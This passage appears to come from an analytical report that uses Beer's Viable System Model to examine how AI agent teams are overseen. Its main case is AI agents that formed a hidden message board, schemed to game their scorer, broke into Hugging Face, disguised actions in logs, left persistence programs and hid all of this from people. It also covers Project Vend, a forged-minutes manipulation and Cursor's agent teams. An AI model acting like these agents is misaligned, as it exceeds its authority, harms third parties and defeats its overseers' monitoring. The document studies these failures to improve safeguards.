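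Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. On July 8, agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents aimed to trick the program that would score their work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out there how the scoring worked. They believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have received full marks for answers they had worked out in the first few hours.

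Within days the agents had set up several functions in Beer's model. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Agents used standard words for owning, holding and vetoing a task to avoid spoiling each other's work, a function Beer calls System Two. The rules worked unevenly. One agent asked for consent before emailing the owner of a dataset and obeyed another agent's veto. A different agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

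This organisation served the agents' aims at OpenAI's expense. Ulrich had warned that Beer's functions can make an organisation effective whatever its purpose, and here they appeared in a group that its owner did not know existed. An overseer assigned to each agent would have been watching the wrong unit, because the group made the important decisions.

### Who knew, and when

None of the agents told a person about the attack. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions and found only three to six agents that had considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. Many more recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. Yet of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, over 90% joined in. At least one refused, but it did not report the others.

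A channel for reporting to people would have been easy to add, and a single report might have been enough. But so few agents looked for one that nobody could have relied on them to use it. Other agents treated the board as the authority to consult, so they raised their concerns with the group causing the problem.

People at OpenAI noticed parts of the activity several times, as its report shows.

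| Date | What people learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training were using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Agents went on using the board |
| June 27 | An alarm led responders to a message board in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had administrator access to the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on July 7 |
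| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data were affected |
| July 19 | An alarm reported unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the tests that day |
| July 20 | Evidence linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

An alarm reached the on-call staff two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but it went no further. Even after the July 5 investigation, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The algedonic channel failed at its receiving end. Somebody investigated the alarm correctly, but no rule required them to stop the run or escalate the matter.

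The July 5 response also treated the problem as a fault in the software store. Responders closed the security gaps they had found, but the tests resumed with the same impossible tasks and a model that had already learned in training to communicate this way. Agents had a new message board one day later.

The audit channel was missing during the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not applied them to every run in which models used tools. The technical report estimates that the monitors in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after improving its monitors with the incident in mind, and the estimate means little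 without knowing how many false alarms the same monitors would raise.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the remaining agents out on July 13, a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The victims were the first to recognise the attack, and they did so without relying on OpenAI's reports.

### What a fast central stop adds

In August OpenAI made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Detectors examine the model's internal activity as it writes and pass doubtful cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing. According to OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines four automated layers before a case reaches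 a person.

The most serious alerts go to on-call staff at any hour. If the staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. This rule is better than the one NASA's managers applied to Columbia, which required engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe. It would also have changed the outcome in June, because the activity the on-call staff found was real.

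OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further safeguards on November 18. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks all research jobs in which a model produces output. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down, so an agent could not keep running by disabling it.

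Self-governing units can't easily supply this kind of control. A local overseer can stop its own unit, but a group like the one on the message board spans many units, and its other members can continue when some stop. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended them. Activity fell sharply, but about 23 hours later, agents that were still running copied private source code from Hugging Face, which a stop covering every agent would have prevented.

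The 35 seconds begin only after somebody decides to use the stop. On July 19 the alarm sounded at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. Under the new targets, an alert may take 30 minutes to reach staff and their decision another 30, so the halt itself would add about 1% to that hour. On July 11, agents were sharing Hugging Face's own credentials on the board 26 minutes after they first extracted confidential data from the company. OpenAI would now gain more from faster detection and decisions than from a faster stop.

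A central stop also relies on monitors to detect problems, and the monitors rely on records of what the agents did. At least 96 of the records Wijk and colleagues examined, about 7%, contained actions that agents had disguised as other actions, though all the cases they found were small tests. However, OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read different logs from the records the investigators received. An audit channel needs a record that the audited agents cannot write to.

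Stopping all the agents does not undo the changes they have already made. On July 19, agents running on a different model found access material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator rights. Some agents had also set up small programs that would send information to the board after their runs ended. Responders therefore have to find and remove such material and programs before restarting anything, which takes much longer than 35 seconds.

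Staff may also hesitate to order a stop that would lose days of work. According to the technical report, OpenAI is developing tools to halt jobs by type of agent, task or workload. Less work would then be lost, which would make a stop easier to order. But the narrower the stop, the more its operator has to know about which agents are involved.

### Agents that manage other agents

The investigators themselves relied on nested agents. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 records to analyse, most of them very long, so they asked GPT-5.6 Sol agents to do the analysis. These agents often managed large trees of sub-agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues judged that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without the agents.

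But the agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, often failed to highlight the most important findings in their reports, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed any. Their experience fits the earlier evidence on overseers that share a model with the agents they oversee. It also shows that a tree of agents does not necessarily reduce the work for the people at the top. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read a thousand pages.

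In Project Vend, a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices. Claudius was too generous to customers, so Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added another Claude agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to manage it. *Project Vend: Phase two*, which Anthropic published in December 2025, reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half.

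The manager had brought discounts under control, but the shop tripled its refunds and doubled its store credits, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some of the generosity had moved to categories that nobody had told the manager to reduce. Both agents also supported a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thought this may have happened in spite of the manager. It gave more credit to fixed procedures, which are closer to Beer's System Two than to a manager. For example, Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

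The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar shop in its newsroom, as Joanna Stern reported that December. One of her colleagues showed Claudius forged board minutes that suspended the authority of the chief executive, Seymour Cash. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which accepted the news after the two discussed it, and the goods became free. Seymour Cash had relied on the agent it was supposed to manage for news about its own authority. A message to the people who had set up the shop would have exposed the forgery.

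Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes a much larger team at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Cursor first let agents of equal rank choose tasks from a shared file, which each agent locked while using it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. When Cursor replaced the locks with a looser method, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

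Cursor then separated planning from the rest of the work. Planners study the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers complete one task at a time without coordinating with each other, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. This design has only part of Beer's recursion, because it nests the planning but each worker governs very little of its own activity.

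Cursor had also tried an integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all workers' changes, but removed it because it delayed the team. A second article, *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), adds that requiring every change to be correct slowed the team because many agents rushed to fix the same small mistake. The company therefore accepted a low, steady rate of errors and recommended a separate clean-up before release.

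That can be sensible for a prototype, but quality then depends on the last check. Programmers outside Cursor who tried the browser's code in the first days after it was published found that it did not compile, and Cursor later fixed it. A standard build tool can detect this failure without a planner's judgement.

None of these teams followed Beer's model deliberately. Tim Kellogg, a software engineer, did use it as a guide, as he described in a January 2026 blog post, *Viable Systems*. He applied the five systems mainly to the parts of a single agent that has to keep working without a person prompting it, so his post contains little about recursion across a team. He found it hard to produce working algedonic signals.

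A plausible reason for this difficulty is that a general assistant may have no single number that rises when it is failing, whereas payment software has obvious quantities to watch, such as duplicate charges. If the agent decides when to signal pain, the signal is another self-report, and a signal based on the user's reactions misses any failure the user hasn't noticed. Kellogg's report is a useful warning that labelling a component "algedonic" does not produce a working alarm, though it covers only his own agents and other builders may find better signals.

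### What field reports can show

Field reports cover conditions that experimenters have not reproduced. The controlled comparisons of team structure used at most a handful of agents on short tasks, whereas thousands of OpenAI's agents ran for days and came up against real companies' defences. Researchers designing an experiment would probably not have planned for a message board with vetoes, recruiters and volunteers who risked failing their own tasks. Even one such case shows that agents meant to be isolated from each other may not be in practice.

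Some comparisons are also possible within a single case. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, though agents also spend longer on harder tasks and so have more time to find it.

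No such comparison exists for the structure of oversight. Nobody ran the same test with a local overseer for every hundred agents, and Anthropic did not run identical shops with and without a manager. Anthropic also changed Claudius's model, tools and instructions during the project, so the improvement in the shop's finances can't be attributed to any one change.

The companies that built the systems also wrote most of the accounts. Anthropic and Cursor sell the kind of agent they describe, but both published unflattering details about their products, and those details are more believable than the successes they report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted records. But OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could redact non-public information from their report. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards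 and its response, so OpenAI's account is the only one of who knew what, and when.

These reports, like the published applications of Beer's model, don't contain enough information to calculate a failure rate. Developers could supply much of the missing information by publishing how many agents they run, how many alarms their monitors raise, how many of those alarms are false, and how often staff stop a job.
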